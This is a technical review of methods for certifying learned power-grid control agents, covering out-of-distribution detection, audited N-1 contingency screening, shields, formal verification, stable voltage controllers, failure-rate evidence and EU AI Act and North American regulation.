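If guarantees fail in unfamiliar conditions, it seems natural to add a detector that recognises them. A detector divides all possible inputs into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. The set of inputs that raise an alarm is an event, so the definition of total variation distance applies to it:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + d_TV(P_X, Q_X)

where P_X and Q_X are the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the new inputs look just like the old ones, no detector can do better than random alarms. A wrong line parameter or a changed protection setting can have exactly this effect at the moment of decision. The distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes may then be large, which is what ruins coverage, while the distance between the inputs alone is zero.

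Even when unfamiliar inputs look different, a designer who knows nothing about them can't guarantee that a detector will find them. Any detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% accepts a region that contains 95% of familiar states. If the unfamiliar states fall in that region, it misses all of them. More familiar data locates the region's border more precisely but doesn't show on which side of it the unfamiliar states will fall. Zhang's scores detected unusual days very well, but Zhang had constructed those days and could measure the result.

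*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) uses the theory of probably approximately correct learning to analyze when algorithms can learn to detect inputs from outside the training distribution. A problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough data, comes close to the best possible detector with high probability for every distribution under consideration. Fang derives a condition that any learnable problem must meet and proves that several broad classes of problem violate it. Fang also finds that the assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable.

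*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that the existing theory is too pessimistic. The negative results apply when one sample size must be enough for every problem in the class. If the required size can vary by problem, several of these results become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for those cases. This helps explain why detectors often work, but it is less useful to a grid company that wants a certificate, because the company would have to know which problem it faces to know whether it has enough data.

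The stronger reply is that real shifts have structure. Rahaman and colleagues assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or road visibility, determines how the environment behaves. They train a generative model of how the data depend on this quantity and use it to produce artificial calibration data for the current value. Robust conformal prediction then has to cover only the model's remaining error, rather than the whole difference between two environments.

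This approach suits grids better than most systems because operators know a great deal about what is changing. They plan maintenance weeks ahead, know the capacity of every new solar park before it connects, and have forecasts of temperature and wind. In the Slovenian data, layouts also come in bursts of a few hours, so an archive that adds each state as soon as its simulation finishes had an earlier match for 59% of states, compared with almost none for a frozen archive. The results of Sanghi and colleagues likewise support using variation that follows the physics rather than random outages.

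Engineers have to supply the assumption of structure, which covers what the calibration data cannot. They can list the quantities that matter, generate cases across the whole range of each, and hand over control whenever a quantity leaves its range.

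## Checking decisions against a power-flow model

A power-flow calculation starts from the present state of the grid, so its accuracy does not depend on the agent's confidence or on whether the agent has met a similar state before. The main obstacles are computing time and errors in the grid model. Each calculation covers one action in one situation, so checking N-1 security requires another calculation for each credible loss of a component.

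### Why fast screening fails under stress

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) reports that one AC power-flow calculation takes about 12 milliseconds on a 300-bus test system. Checking all 268 credible line outages therefore takes about three seconds. That is fast enough to check one action every five minutes, but comparing 50 actions would take almost three minutes, and larger grids have more outages and slower calculations.

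Operators therefore use the linear outage factors to find the dangerous outages and skip the rest. In Manoharan's version, an outage's score r is the worst overload these factors predict on any monitored line. The program skips any outage with r at or below a threshold τ.

A τ chosen from past data can fail when the grid is under more stress than it was in those data. One simple choice is the highest value at which at most 15% of the skipped outages caused an overload in the past data. This worked on the 300-bus system. On a 118-bus and a 1,354-bus system, however, 50% to 86% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload under the greater stress, because scores that had corresponded to low risk now corresponded to high risk.

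Manoharan also tried a threshold that adjusts after each error, as in adaptive conformal inference. This did better but still exceeded the 15% budget on the same two systems. In stressed conditions on the 1,354-bus system, the linear score showed no overload for 97% of the outages that did cause one. Since these outages have the same low scores as harmless ones, no threshold can separate the two. The violation rate stays near 50% unless the program stops skipping outages altogether. The approximations behind the linear factors may explain much of the error.

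### The random audit

Manoharan's solution is to use the score only to save work, and to test a random sample of outages with full AC calculations at every operating point. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the score of every credible outage.
2. Draw a random sample of outages, regardless of their scores, and run the AC calculation for each. This sample is the audit.
3. Go through the possible thresholds from the strictest, which skips the fewest outages, to the loosest. At each one, count the audited outages at or below the threshold (n) and those among them that overload a line (k). Accept the threshold if the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for k violations in n cases is at most α. Stop at the first threshold that fails.
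4. Run the AC calculation for every outage above the last accepted threshold, and skip the rest.

With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, a threshold passes if at least 15 audited outages fall below it and none causes an overload. The minimum rises to 25 audited outages with one overload and 34 with two.

The method is a form of Learn then Test, but it does not require past and future cases to come from the same conditions. The operating point is fixed before the audit begins, and each outage either overloads a line or does not, so only the draw of the sample is random. Suppose 200 outages lie below a threshold and 40 of them would cause an overload. The chance that 15 outages drawn at random from the 200 are all harmless is about 3%. This chance is the same in a familiar layout, in an unprecedented heat wave, and after an action that no human operator would have chosen. The binomial formula gives a slightly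 higher figure, 3.5%, because it assumes the same outage can be drawn more than once, which makes the test a little stricter than necessary.

The fixed order lets every test use the full δ. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it accepts the strictest bad one, which happens with probability at most δ. The order depends only on the scores, which the program has before it runs the audit.

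An inaccurate score makes the method slower but does not weaken the bound. If dangerous outages have low scores, some of them appear in the audit, the thresholds fail, and the program runs the full calculation for every outage.

The bound covers all outages below the threshold, including the audited ones, which pose no hidden risk because the program already has their results. Among the unchecked outages the rate can be higher, up to

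α / (1 − f)

where f is the audited share. If the program audits 40 of 200 outages below the threshold, a bound of 15% allows 30 overloads. All 30 could be among the 160 unchecked outages, which would make the rate there 18.75%.

Taken literally, the published rule would never skip a calculation. Only one outage falls below the strictest threshold, and a sample of one can't show that a rate is below 15%, so the sequence stops immediately. Starting at a threshold chosen from the scores alone, with enough outages below it that the audit would probably be large enough, could fix this, and the proof would still hold. Manoharan's experiments did save calculations, so the code must differ from the printed rule, but the paper does not explain how. If the code took the loosest threshold that passed its test, the proof would not cover the results.

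### Tests on three systems

Manoharan scaled the loads to generate operating points from calm to heavily congested, and set α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1. The program chose the size of each audit from eight options after seeing some of the results, so each test used δ/8, which raises the minimum number of audited outages from 15 to 27. The last column of the table compares the number of AC calculations with the number in a full check.

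| System | Outages per operating point | Overloads among all outages | Overloads among unchecked outages | AC calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses | 173 | 63% | 1.2% | 71% |
| 300 buses | 268 | 4% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 1,354 buses | 1,749 | 34% | 0.3% | 23% or 47% |

The tables give two different costs for the largest system. Only the higher one is consistent with the paper's overall claim of a 29% to 75% saving, because the lower one, 23%, would mean a saving of 77%.

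To test the confidence level, Manoharan divided the outages into groups of about 1,000 and repeated the audits with 40 random seeds. The violation rate exceeded 15% in 5.8% of the groups on the 118-bus system and in none on the other two systems. δ allows this in up to 10% of groups. With one operating point at a time, the rate never exceeded 15%.

On the 1,354-bus system under stress, an ordinary screen that relies on the linear score ran the AC calculation for only 1% of outages, and 33.5% of those it skipped would have caused an overload. Adding a 10% safety margin to the screen made no difference. Checking only the outages with the highest scores, with as many calculations as the audited method used, lowered the rate to 6.8%, but this rate would have been unknown without an audit. The audited method reached 1.1%. It probably did well despite the poor score because the audit identifies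 which operating points are under stress. The program checks nearly every outage at those points and can safely skip most outages at calm ones.

In a separate test, a change of controller changed the operating points. Manoharan set the threshold on the 300-bus system with data from an operator who spreads changes in load proportionally over the generators, then switched to an optimiser that minimises cost and ignores outages. The share of outages that would cause an overload rose from 30% to 61%. With the old threshold, 16.6% of the unchecked outages would have caused an overload, slightly above the budget. The audited method kept the rate at 4.3%, but its saving in calculations fell to 16%. The saving would be similarly small for an agent that often pushes the grid into insecure states.

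### A violation rate is weaker than N-1 security

N-1 security requires that no single credible outage overload a line, whereas Manoharan's bound allows a share α of the skipped outages to do so. Even excellent test results can fall short of N-1 security. On the 300-bus system, about 200 outages per operating point remained unchecked, and 0.5% of them, or about one per operating point on average, would overload a line. Operators can reduce the danger by always checking the outages with the worst consequences, but they cannot use the bound to identify which of the others are dangerous.

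A stricter α soon removes the saving. At α = 0.01, a single audit needs 230 outages without an overload, and the correction for eight audit sizes raises this to 437. The 118-bus and 300-bus systems don't have that many outages, so the program has to check every one. The audit still saved calculations only on the 1,354-bus system, where it avoided about a quarter of them. Raising the confidence requires far fewer additional checks. At α = 0.15, a single audit needs 15 outages without an overload, or 50 for the bound to hold at all 288 decisions in a day with 90% confidence.

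The certificate covers only thermal limits, so a grid that passes can still have voltages outside their range after an outage. Manoharan also excluded outages for which the AC calculation found no solution, about 5% on the 300-bus system, because these disconnect part of the network. The violation rate stayed within budget even when these outages were counted as violations, but an outage that cuts off customers is worse than an overloaded line, and the program should not be allowed to skip it.

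The proof applies to any controller, because the method checks the operating point regardless of how the controller arrived at it. None of the tests used a trained learning agent, so it is unknown how much computing time the method would save with one.

### Shields that simulate before acting

A shield simulates the agent's proposed action and blocks it if a limit would be broken in the next step. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) measures the benefits and drawbacks of such simulations on the 14-bus grid. The researchers trained a network to copy two expert programs. The greedy expert simulates every action and picks the one that gives the lowest line loading. The N-1 expert also simulates the loss of single lines after each action. In the test below, an opponent disabled a random line twice a day for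 four hours.

| Controller | Days completed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 86.3% | 0.6 ms |
| Network with a simulated check | 89.6% | 11 ms |
| Network with a check and greedy search | 93.8% | 33 ms |
| Network with a check and N-1 search | 95.2% | 93 ms |
| Greedy expert | 81.8% | 0.7 s |
| N-1 expert | 92.4% | 4.7 s |

The greedy expert simulated every action but completed fewer days than the network that simulated none. An action that gives the lowest loading in the next five minutes can leave the grid in a layout that fails when another line drops out. The trained network had also learned from the N-1 expert, so it could avoid some of these layouts without simulating them. The best combination was about 50 times faster than the N-1 expert, so it probably needed the full search for only about 2% of decisions.

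An N-1 check is harder to satisfy on a larger grid. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) tested one on the 118-bus grid of the 2022 competition. A network ranks the possible switching actions, and the agent simulates the top ten under the loss of each line, except for one line whose loss always starts a cascade. It then takes the action with the lowest loading in the worst case. If all ten lead to an overload after some outage, the agent drops the N-1 criterion and considers only the intact grid, so the check doesn't guarantee that the chosen action meets the criterion. The check raised the average competition score from 43.84 to 44.43, but the standard deviation between random seeds was more than 3, so the gain may be due to chance. With about 180 lines, the check takes some 1,800 power-flow calculations per decision, or more than 20 seconds at the speed Manoharan measured.

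Malik separates the two tasks more strictly. A high-level policy, trained on the 14-bus grid without any safety rule, chooses between doing nothing and disconnecting one line. A low-level program replaces that choice with doing nothing if the one-step check described earlier predicts any line above 98% of its limit. Malik tested the design in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps, or almost 17 hours, each with a forced line outage. An ordinary PPO agent survived an average of 50 steps without the shield and 158 with it, and the shield blocked 23.6 actions per episode. The hierarchical agent with the shield survived all 200 steps, with an average peak loading of 0.85.

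The shield can hardly explain that last result, since it blocked only 0.25 actions per episode, or one in 800 steps. Malik did not report results for the hierarchical agent without the shield in this test, so the shield's contribution is unclear. If the episodes are independent, 20 episodes without a failure put the failure rate below about 11% per episode with 90% confidence.

The shielded PPO agent is more informative about the limits of shields. Malik describes safety under the shield as an invariant, but the agent's peak loading averaged 1.14. A forced outage can overload a line before the agent can act. The shield then blocks every action that would leave the overload in place and defaults to doing nothing, without checking whether that is safe. Disconnecting lines is also a poor remedy, because each disconnection removes capacity from the grid.

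A shield can keep every limit only if some safe action is always available. Control barrier functions turn this into a condition on each step. Take as the safety margin h the distance of the most heavily loaded line from its limit, so that a loading of 0.9 gives h = 0.1. The usual condition for decisions in discrete steps is

h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − κ) h(s_t)

with κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.2, a margin of 0.10 may shrink to 0.08 in one step but no further, so a sequence of actions that meets the condition never reaches an overload. The difficult part is proving that such an action exists in every state, including those just after the loss of a line. Malik tested a filter of this kind in place of the plain shield. The agent again survived all 200 steps, with a slightly lower peak loading of 0.83, but this is a test result and does not prove that a suitable action always exists.

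Malik ran the agents on a larger grid without retraining them. All versions survived the full 200 steps, including the one with neither hierarchy nor shield, so the test was too easy to show whether either improves survival. The description of this grid is also inconsistent, because it lists 59 lines and 118 buses, but connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 lines.

Some designs avoid simulation at run time. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) restricts the action set in advance, excluding every configuration that connects a generator or load to only one line, so that losing one line can't cut anything off. The rule does not check line loadings, and it gives less protection during maintenance, because if one of two lines at a busbar is already out, a generator there depends on the other.

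*Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour, 2026) replaces the power-flow check with a trained classifier. Its agents control power-electronic links between the feeders of a distribution network. A formula keeps every action within the links' own limits. The classifier predicts whether the proposed actions would keep the surrounding network within its voltage limits, and a second policy corrects them if it predicts they would not. The paper derives only probabilistic "soft-guarantees" for the voltage limits. The classifier, like the safety critic described earlier, can be wrong at the same time as the agent when the state is unfamiliar.

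### Proofs for a whole range of loads

A shield checks one situation at a time, whereas formal verification proves in advance that a neural network's outputs stay within a bound for every input in a chosen region. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to networks that imitate an optimal power-flow program. Like reinforcement-learning agents, these networks take a grid state as input and output a control decision. The region contains every combination of loads in which each is between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

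The networks consist of units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. To find the largest possible output, the verifier replaces each unit with straight lines that lie above and below it. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is

max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

For example, a small network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output max(0, x) + max(0, −x) has a true maximum of 1. Each unit alone can reach 1, so adding the separate maxima gives a bound of 2. The lines that bound the units from above, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to exactly 1 because they reflect that the two units can't both be large at once. In deeper networks a gap usually remains. The verifier can narrow it by splitting a unit's range at zero, since the unit is exactly linear on either side, but every split can double the number of cases.

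The verifier can only confirm or refute that a violation stays below a given size. Giraud and colleagues therefore repeatedly halved the range of possible sizes and kept the smallest bound they could prove. The time limit was 100 seconds for the two smaller systems and 300 seconds for the two larger ones. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on a quickly computed form of the bound. The table gives voltage violations for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. The violations are in per unit, where 0.1 is 10% of the nominal voltage.

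| System | Largest in 5,000 tests, ordinary training | Largest in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

The penalty reduced the bound on the largest system by a factor of about 150, to 0.35, but a voltage 35% outside its permitted range is still far too much for a real grid. The largest violation in tests on that system rose from 0.01 to 0.05, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. The penalty therefore seems to have made the network much easier to verify without making it safer in ordinary cases.

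The results for line limits were better on the 57-bus system, where the team proved that no combination of loads in the region overloads a line in the network's predicted flows. On the other systems the bound stayed above zero, but it was at most a seventh of what it was with ordinary training.

However, the flows and the power drawn at each bus are both calculated from the voltages the network predicts, and the calculated power can differ from the actual demand. On the 793-bus system, the version with the penalty matched active power at individual loads to only 84.9% on average and reactive power to 72.0%, compared with 89.5% and 81.7% for ordinary training. Proving that the predicted flows stay within their limits therefore does not guarantee that the actual flows on the grid will.

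The other design predicts only the generators' output and voltage, and a conventional power-flow solver calculates the rest. This matches the loads exactly, but the solver works by repeated approximation and the verifier can't pass bounds through it, so the proof covers the generators but not line flows. With the penalty, the bound on generator voltages fell to between 0.00 and 0.10.

A proof adds no time during operation. The networks that predict all voltages were 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than the optimal power-flow program, and those that rely on a power-flow solver were 40 to 140 times faster. Before operation, the penalty lengthened training on the largest system from 20 to 28 hours, and the search for bounds took additional time.

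Each proof also applies to only one grid layout, because the formulas contain the layout as fixed numbers. The Slovenian grid went through 1,785 layouts in seven months. Each new layout created by switching or an outage would need its own proof, so the method is a poor fit for agents that split substations. It is better suited to agents that adjust generators on a fixed grid.

Larger or more detailed models make the proofs harder. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) proves its learned stability criterion only for small systems, because computing time rises steeply with size. For medium-sized systems, it uses samples instead of a proof and judges the criterion's validity to be "almost assured". Reachability analysis has a similar limit. It computes an envelope around every path the grid could take after a disturbance, so it covers the fast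 movements that a power-flow calculation leaves out. According to *Power System CBFs* (2026), earlier work used the method to verify stability and voltage limits on a 30-bus system without simplifying the model, and such results show that it is feasible for systems of moderate size.

### Voltage controllers that are stable by design

A designer can restrict a neural network's structure so that every possible set of weights has the desired property, instead of verifying the network after training. This has worked for voltage control in distribution grids, where solar inverters supply or absorb reactive power. If the inverters respond too strongly to each other, the voltage can start to oscillate. According to *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021), reinforcement learning without a stability constraint can produce controllers with this instability. Its constrained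 controllers were stable, and the objective they were trained to minimize was on average about 18% lower than with the best linear controller.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, extended the idea to inverters that exchange measurements. At each step, the inverters move their reactive power q part of the way towards the output of a network φ, which depends on the voltages v:

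q(t+1) = q(t) + ε(φ(v(t)) − q(t))
v(t) = X q(t) + v̂

Here X describes how strongly reactive power changes the voltages, v̂ is the voltage without it, and ε is the step size. The controllers must together respond to higher voltage with less reactive power:

(φ(v) − φ(v′))ᵀ (v − v′) ≤ 0

for any two sets of voltages v and v′. The voltages then settle at a single equilibrium if

ε < min{1, 2 / (1 + L²‖X‖²)}

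where L limits how steeply φ can change. The proof shows that the squared distance from the equilibrium, weighted by the inverse of X, shrinks at every step by at least the factor (1 − ε)² + ε²L²‖X‖². This factor is below 1 exactly when ε meets the condition.

A single inverter with φ(v) = −L(v − 1) shows why the step size ε matters. Each step multiplies the voltage's distance from equilibrium by 1 − ε(1 + LX). If LX = 3 and ε = 0.6, the factor is −1.4, so the voltage overshoots equilibrium at every step and the deviation grows by 40% each time. With ε = 0.15, the factor is 0.4 and the deviation shrinks by 60% a step. The theorem requires ε to be below 0.2, although any positive value below 0.5 would work in this case.

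To meet the condition on φ, Yuan and colleagues build a neural network that is convex in the voltages and use its negative gradient as the controller. The gradient of a convex function satisfies the reverse inequality, so the negative gradient satisfies the condition whatever the network's weights are. The condition therefore holds even for voltages that never occurred in training, which is a much stronger guarantee than any uncertainty score can offer.

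It still guarantees only stability, so a high voltage can settle steadily above its limit if the inverters lack the capacity to correct it. The proof uses a linear model of a grid without loops and assumes that active power stays constant while the voltages settle. For the full nonlinear equations, it guarantees stability only close to the equilibrium. The practical version also limits each inverter's output to its capacity, which the analysis of the network design leaves out. This is harmless for an inverter that reacts only to its own voltage, because its falling response curve becomes flat at the limit and never rises. But it could break the inequality for inverters that satisfy the condition only jointly.

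The team trained the controllers to imitate an optimal power-flow program and tested them on a 49-bus model of a university campus with 13 solar plants. The design is hard to apply to switching. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) notes that such proofs require a suitable Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from equilibrium, in advance and that they handle several complex constraints poorly. Splitting a substation also changes the matrix X, so a proof for the old layout no longer applies.

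### Choosing a method and trusting the grid model

The methods answer different questions, so a grid company might combine several of them.

| Method | What it limits | Main assumptions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited N-1 screening | Share of skipped outages that overload a line | Correct AC model, random audit | 0.8 s instead of 3 s per operating point on 300 buses |
| One-step shield | Overloads in the next step | Correct model, no disturbance, a safe action exists | 11 ms per decision on 14 buses |
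| Formal verification | Largest violation for any load in a region | Correct model, fixed layout | Minutes per search beforehand, none in operation |
| Stability by design | Growing voltage oscillations | Linear model without loops, constant active power | None in operation beyond the controller itself |

The shield and the audited screen are the best combination for an agent that switches substations. The shield can reject actions that cause an immediate overload, and the audited screen can then check the remaining actions against possible outages. If policy requires full N-1 security and three seconds are available, checking every outage is simpler and gives a stronger result. Formal verification and stability by design suit controllers that adjust generators or voltages on a grid whose layout rarely changes.

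All four depend on the grid model. If the model's limit for a line is too high, both the shield and the audited screen can approve an overload. The audit doesn't catch this error because it compares the linear score with the AC model, not with the grid. A random audit protects against unfamiliar operating points, but not against an error that is the same in every calculation.

A safety margin can cover errors of a known size. Malik's threshold of 98% leaves room for an error of about 2% in the predicted loading. For voltage control, Yuan and colleagues prove that model errors and noisy measurements move the voltages away from equilibrium by an amount that grows with the size of the error, so a small error does not suddenly make the controller unstable. The effect of an error is not gradual with line protection, which disconnects an overloaded line outright.

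The differences between predicted and measured flows after each action could be used to calibrate the margin. Predictions about line outages, on which every N-1 check relies, are harder to test because they can't be compared with measurements until the line fails. The 1,354-bus system has 1,749 credible line outages at each operating point, and on a real grid most of them may not happen for years.

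## The evidence grid operators and regulators require

Serious failures on a transmission grid are rare, so proving a low failure rate requires a very long record. The 2026 challenge controller, among the best so far, failed in 19 of 208 simulated weeks. A grid company might want an agent that fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 weeks, or less than once in about 19 years.

### How long a record it takes

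With α = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2. The company therefore needs 2,995 weeks without a failure, which is about 57 years. The table also shows how long a record it needs if it decides in advance to allow one failure.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Weeks, with no failure | Weeks, with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 20 weeks fail | 59 (1.1 years) | 93 (1.8 years) |
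| Fewer than 1 in 100 weeks fail | 299 (5.7 years) | 473 (9.1 years) |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 weeks fail | 2,995 (57 years) | 4,742 (91 years) |

An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 weeks, a tenth of the maximum allowed, still has a 26% chance of failing this test because of at least one failure in 2,995 weeks.

Retraining an agent restarts its count of weeks without a failure, so an agent retrained every year can build up at most 52. Even a perfect year only puts the failure rate below 5.6% a week, or roughly three failures a year. Pooling the records of 57 companies doesn't solve the problem, because each would run a different agent on a different grid. Neighbouring grids also share storms, so their weeks are not independent.

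A company can collect some evidence in shadow mode, where the agent receives live data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. An agent that proposes an action every five minutes makes 105,120 proposals a year, and engineers can run a power-flow check on each. But the agent only sees states that the human operators' decisions led to, and its own decisions might have led to different states within hours.

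### What simulation can and cannot supply

Computing time is not the main obstacle to simulating 57 years. The 2,995 weeks contain about six million five-minute steps. Manoharan measured 12 milliseconds per AC calculation on 300 buses. At that speed, one calculation per step takes about 20 hours on a single processor, and a full N-1 check at every step takes about seven months, or a day if split across a few hundred processors.

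The harder problem is that the count bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. By the total variation bound given earlier, the real rate can be higher by up to ρ, the distance between real and simulated weeks. To claim a real failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, the company could allow 0.0005 for the simulated rate and 0.0005 for ρ. It would then need 5,990 simulated weeks without a failure and have to show that ρ is within its limit. Testing that directly would again take thousands of real weeks.

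Records of individual components help because they accumulate much faster. A company with 1,000 lines gains 1,000 line-years of fault data every year, and a simulator can use the fault rates to generate weeks of operation that never happened. How faults coincide is much harder to learn. Suppose two lines are each out of service 0.1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are out together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of each line's outage time coincides with the other's, both are out together for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times as long.

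Rare-event sampling reduces the number of runs. In importance sampling, engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correct for this with weights:

r̂ = (1/n) Σ_i F_i · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here F_i is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, p(x_i) is the probability of that week's conditions on the real grid, and q(x_i) is their probability in the simulation. Suppose a certain double fault occurs in 1 in 200 weeks and the agent fails in 10% of those weeks, so the true failure rate is 0.0005. If half of 2,000 simulated weeks contain the fault, about 100 runs fail. Each has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, so the estimate is 100 × 0.01 / 2,000 = 0.0005, with a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would take about 210,000 weeks to reach the same precision.

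However, only the other 1,000 runs cover weeks without the double fault. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate in such weeks is 0.3%, three times the target for the whole grid. Importance sampling is a very efficient way to measure a known danger, but engineers still need to run thousands of ordinary weeks to look for unknown ones. The weights also depend on p. If the double fault is twice as common as estimated from the records, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the error.

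A related method, splitting, breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose a line reaches 95% of its limit in 10% of weeks, an overload follows in 10% of those weeks, and a blackout follows 10% of the overloads. Blackouts then occur in 1 in 1,000 weeks, but a few hundred simulation runs can estimate the probability of each step, because the runs for each later step start from saved states in which the previous step has already happened. Splitting suits failures that develop gradually and helps much less when a single fault causes a sudden collapse.

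### Which grid agents the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Whether a grid agent is high-risk depends on the meaning of "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are the most detailed official interpretation so far, and they define the term narrowly. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

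According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the company that uses it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The draft excludes systems that only inform people or optimise costs.

An agent that switches lines by itself to relieve overloads would probably be high-risk, judging by the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. The page has no example of an agent that switches lines or substations, but in its closest examples, a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic flow without triggering changes is not.

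An agent that only recommends actions is harder to classify. In the Commission's electricity examples, a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk, because the operator decides what to do and the grid can operate safely without it. Anomaly detection that supports decisions about load distribution or grid stability is high-risk, but on the same page the Commission exempts anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. A tool that recommends a substation split to an operator resembles both the high-risk and the exempt examples.

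The draft may also cover the monitor around an agent, because one of its six safety functions is to control or supervise another system that performs a safety function. A learned uncertainty score arguably does this if it determines when an agent that protects the grid must hand over to an optimiser.

Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry's association, wants the high-risk category to cover only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply. It warns that documentation and logging duties could force companies to shut down useful algorithms. This is a real concern for a small forecasting tool, but less so for an agent that can disconnect a line, since engineers need detailed logs to calibrate and audit such an agent anyway.

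### What the Act requires and from when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, avoid over-relying on it, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it. They can achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup plans.

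Neither article requires an uncertainty estimate or sets a numerical level. Article 9 comes closest to requiring a statistical guarantee, because providers must test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Providers choose the thresholds themselves, so a weekly failure rate of 5% or 0.1% could comply if it is appropriate to the system's purpose.

The methods described earlier could still help a provider comply. An optimiser that takes over from the agent is a backup, and a well-calibrated alarm gives an operator a reason to intervene. An uncertainty score without calibration would be weak evidence of compliance with either article.

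These duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in electricity supply, from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. McCann FitzGerald adds that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. Grid agents need regular retraining, so a company will have to decide whether new weights, or a new list of permitted actions, count as a significant design change.

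Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines for these standards in 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Until they appear, a company has no officially recognised way to prove that its agent is robust enough.

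### Robustness standards and North American rules

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The properties it covers include stability, which means that the output stays the same when the input varies, and reachability, which is whether a system can get into a given set of states. Tjhay and colleagues point out that the standard mainly suits tasks such as classification and gives no performance metrics for these properties.

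They therefore built their own for the tests with altered measurements described earlier. For stability, they count the steps at which the agent's action changes:

Σ_t 1[a′_t ≠ a_t]

where a_t is the action with correct measurements and a′_t the action with altered ones. For reachability, they count the steps before the grid fails. They also score how similar the two actions are, because moving the same line to the other busbar is a smaller change than splitting a different substation.

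Stability alone would be a poor basis for approval. An agent that never acts is perfectly stable, but in one of the tests above, doing nothing kept the 14-bus grid running for only about a tenth of a month. The number of steps before failure is closer to what an operator cares about, but it is a test result without a confidence level. Engineers could add a confidence level by testing the agent on independent episodes and calculating a Clopper–Pearson limit.

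The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards in North America. Its standard for real-time transmission operations, TOP-001, requires operators to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, whether a person or a program chose the last action. The standard contains no separate test for learned agents.

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator that manages about 90% of the load in Texas, presents explainable AI as a remedy for engineers' reluctance to trust models they can't interpret. Some of the methods it covers calculate how much each input contributed to a prediction. These calculations can help an operator find a wrong sensor reading, but they don't replace an uncertainty estimate because they don't show whether the training data included similar grid states.

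### Where learned agents stand in control rooms

ERCOT's white paper lists two current uses of machine learning: forecasting the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible loads, and detecting anomalies in market prices. It lists reinforcement learning as a technique that could help balance supply and demand. ERCOT also expects "AI-driven automation" to improve real-time control.

PJM, which coordinates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., sets a clearer limit. Its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. HyperQ, the tool PJM has already deployed, reviews applications from new power plants to connect to the grid. The possible uses Khan lists include planning outages, improving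 forecasts, assessing transformers and training operators.

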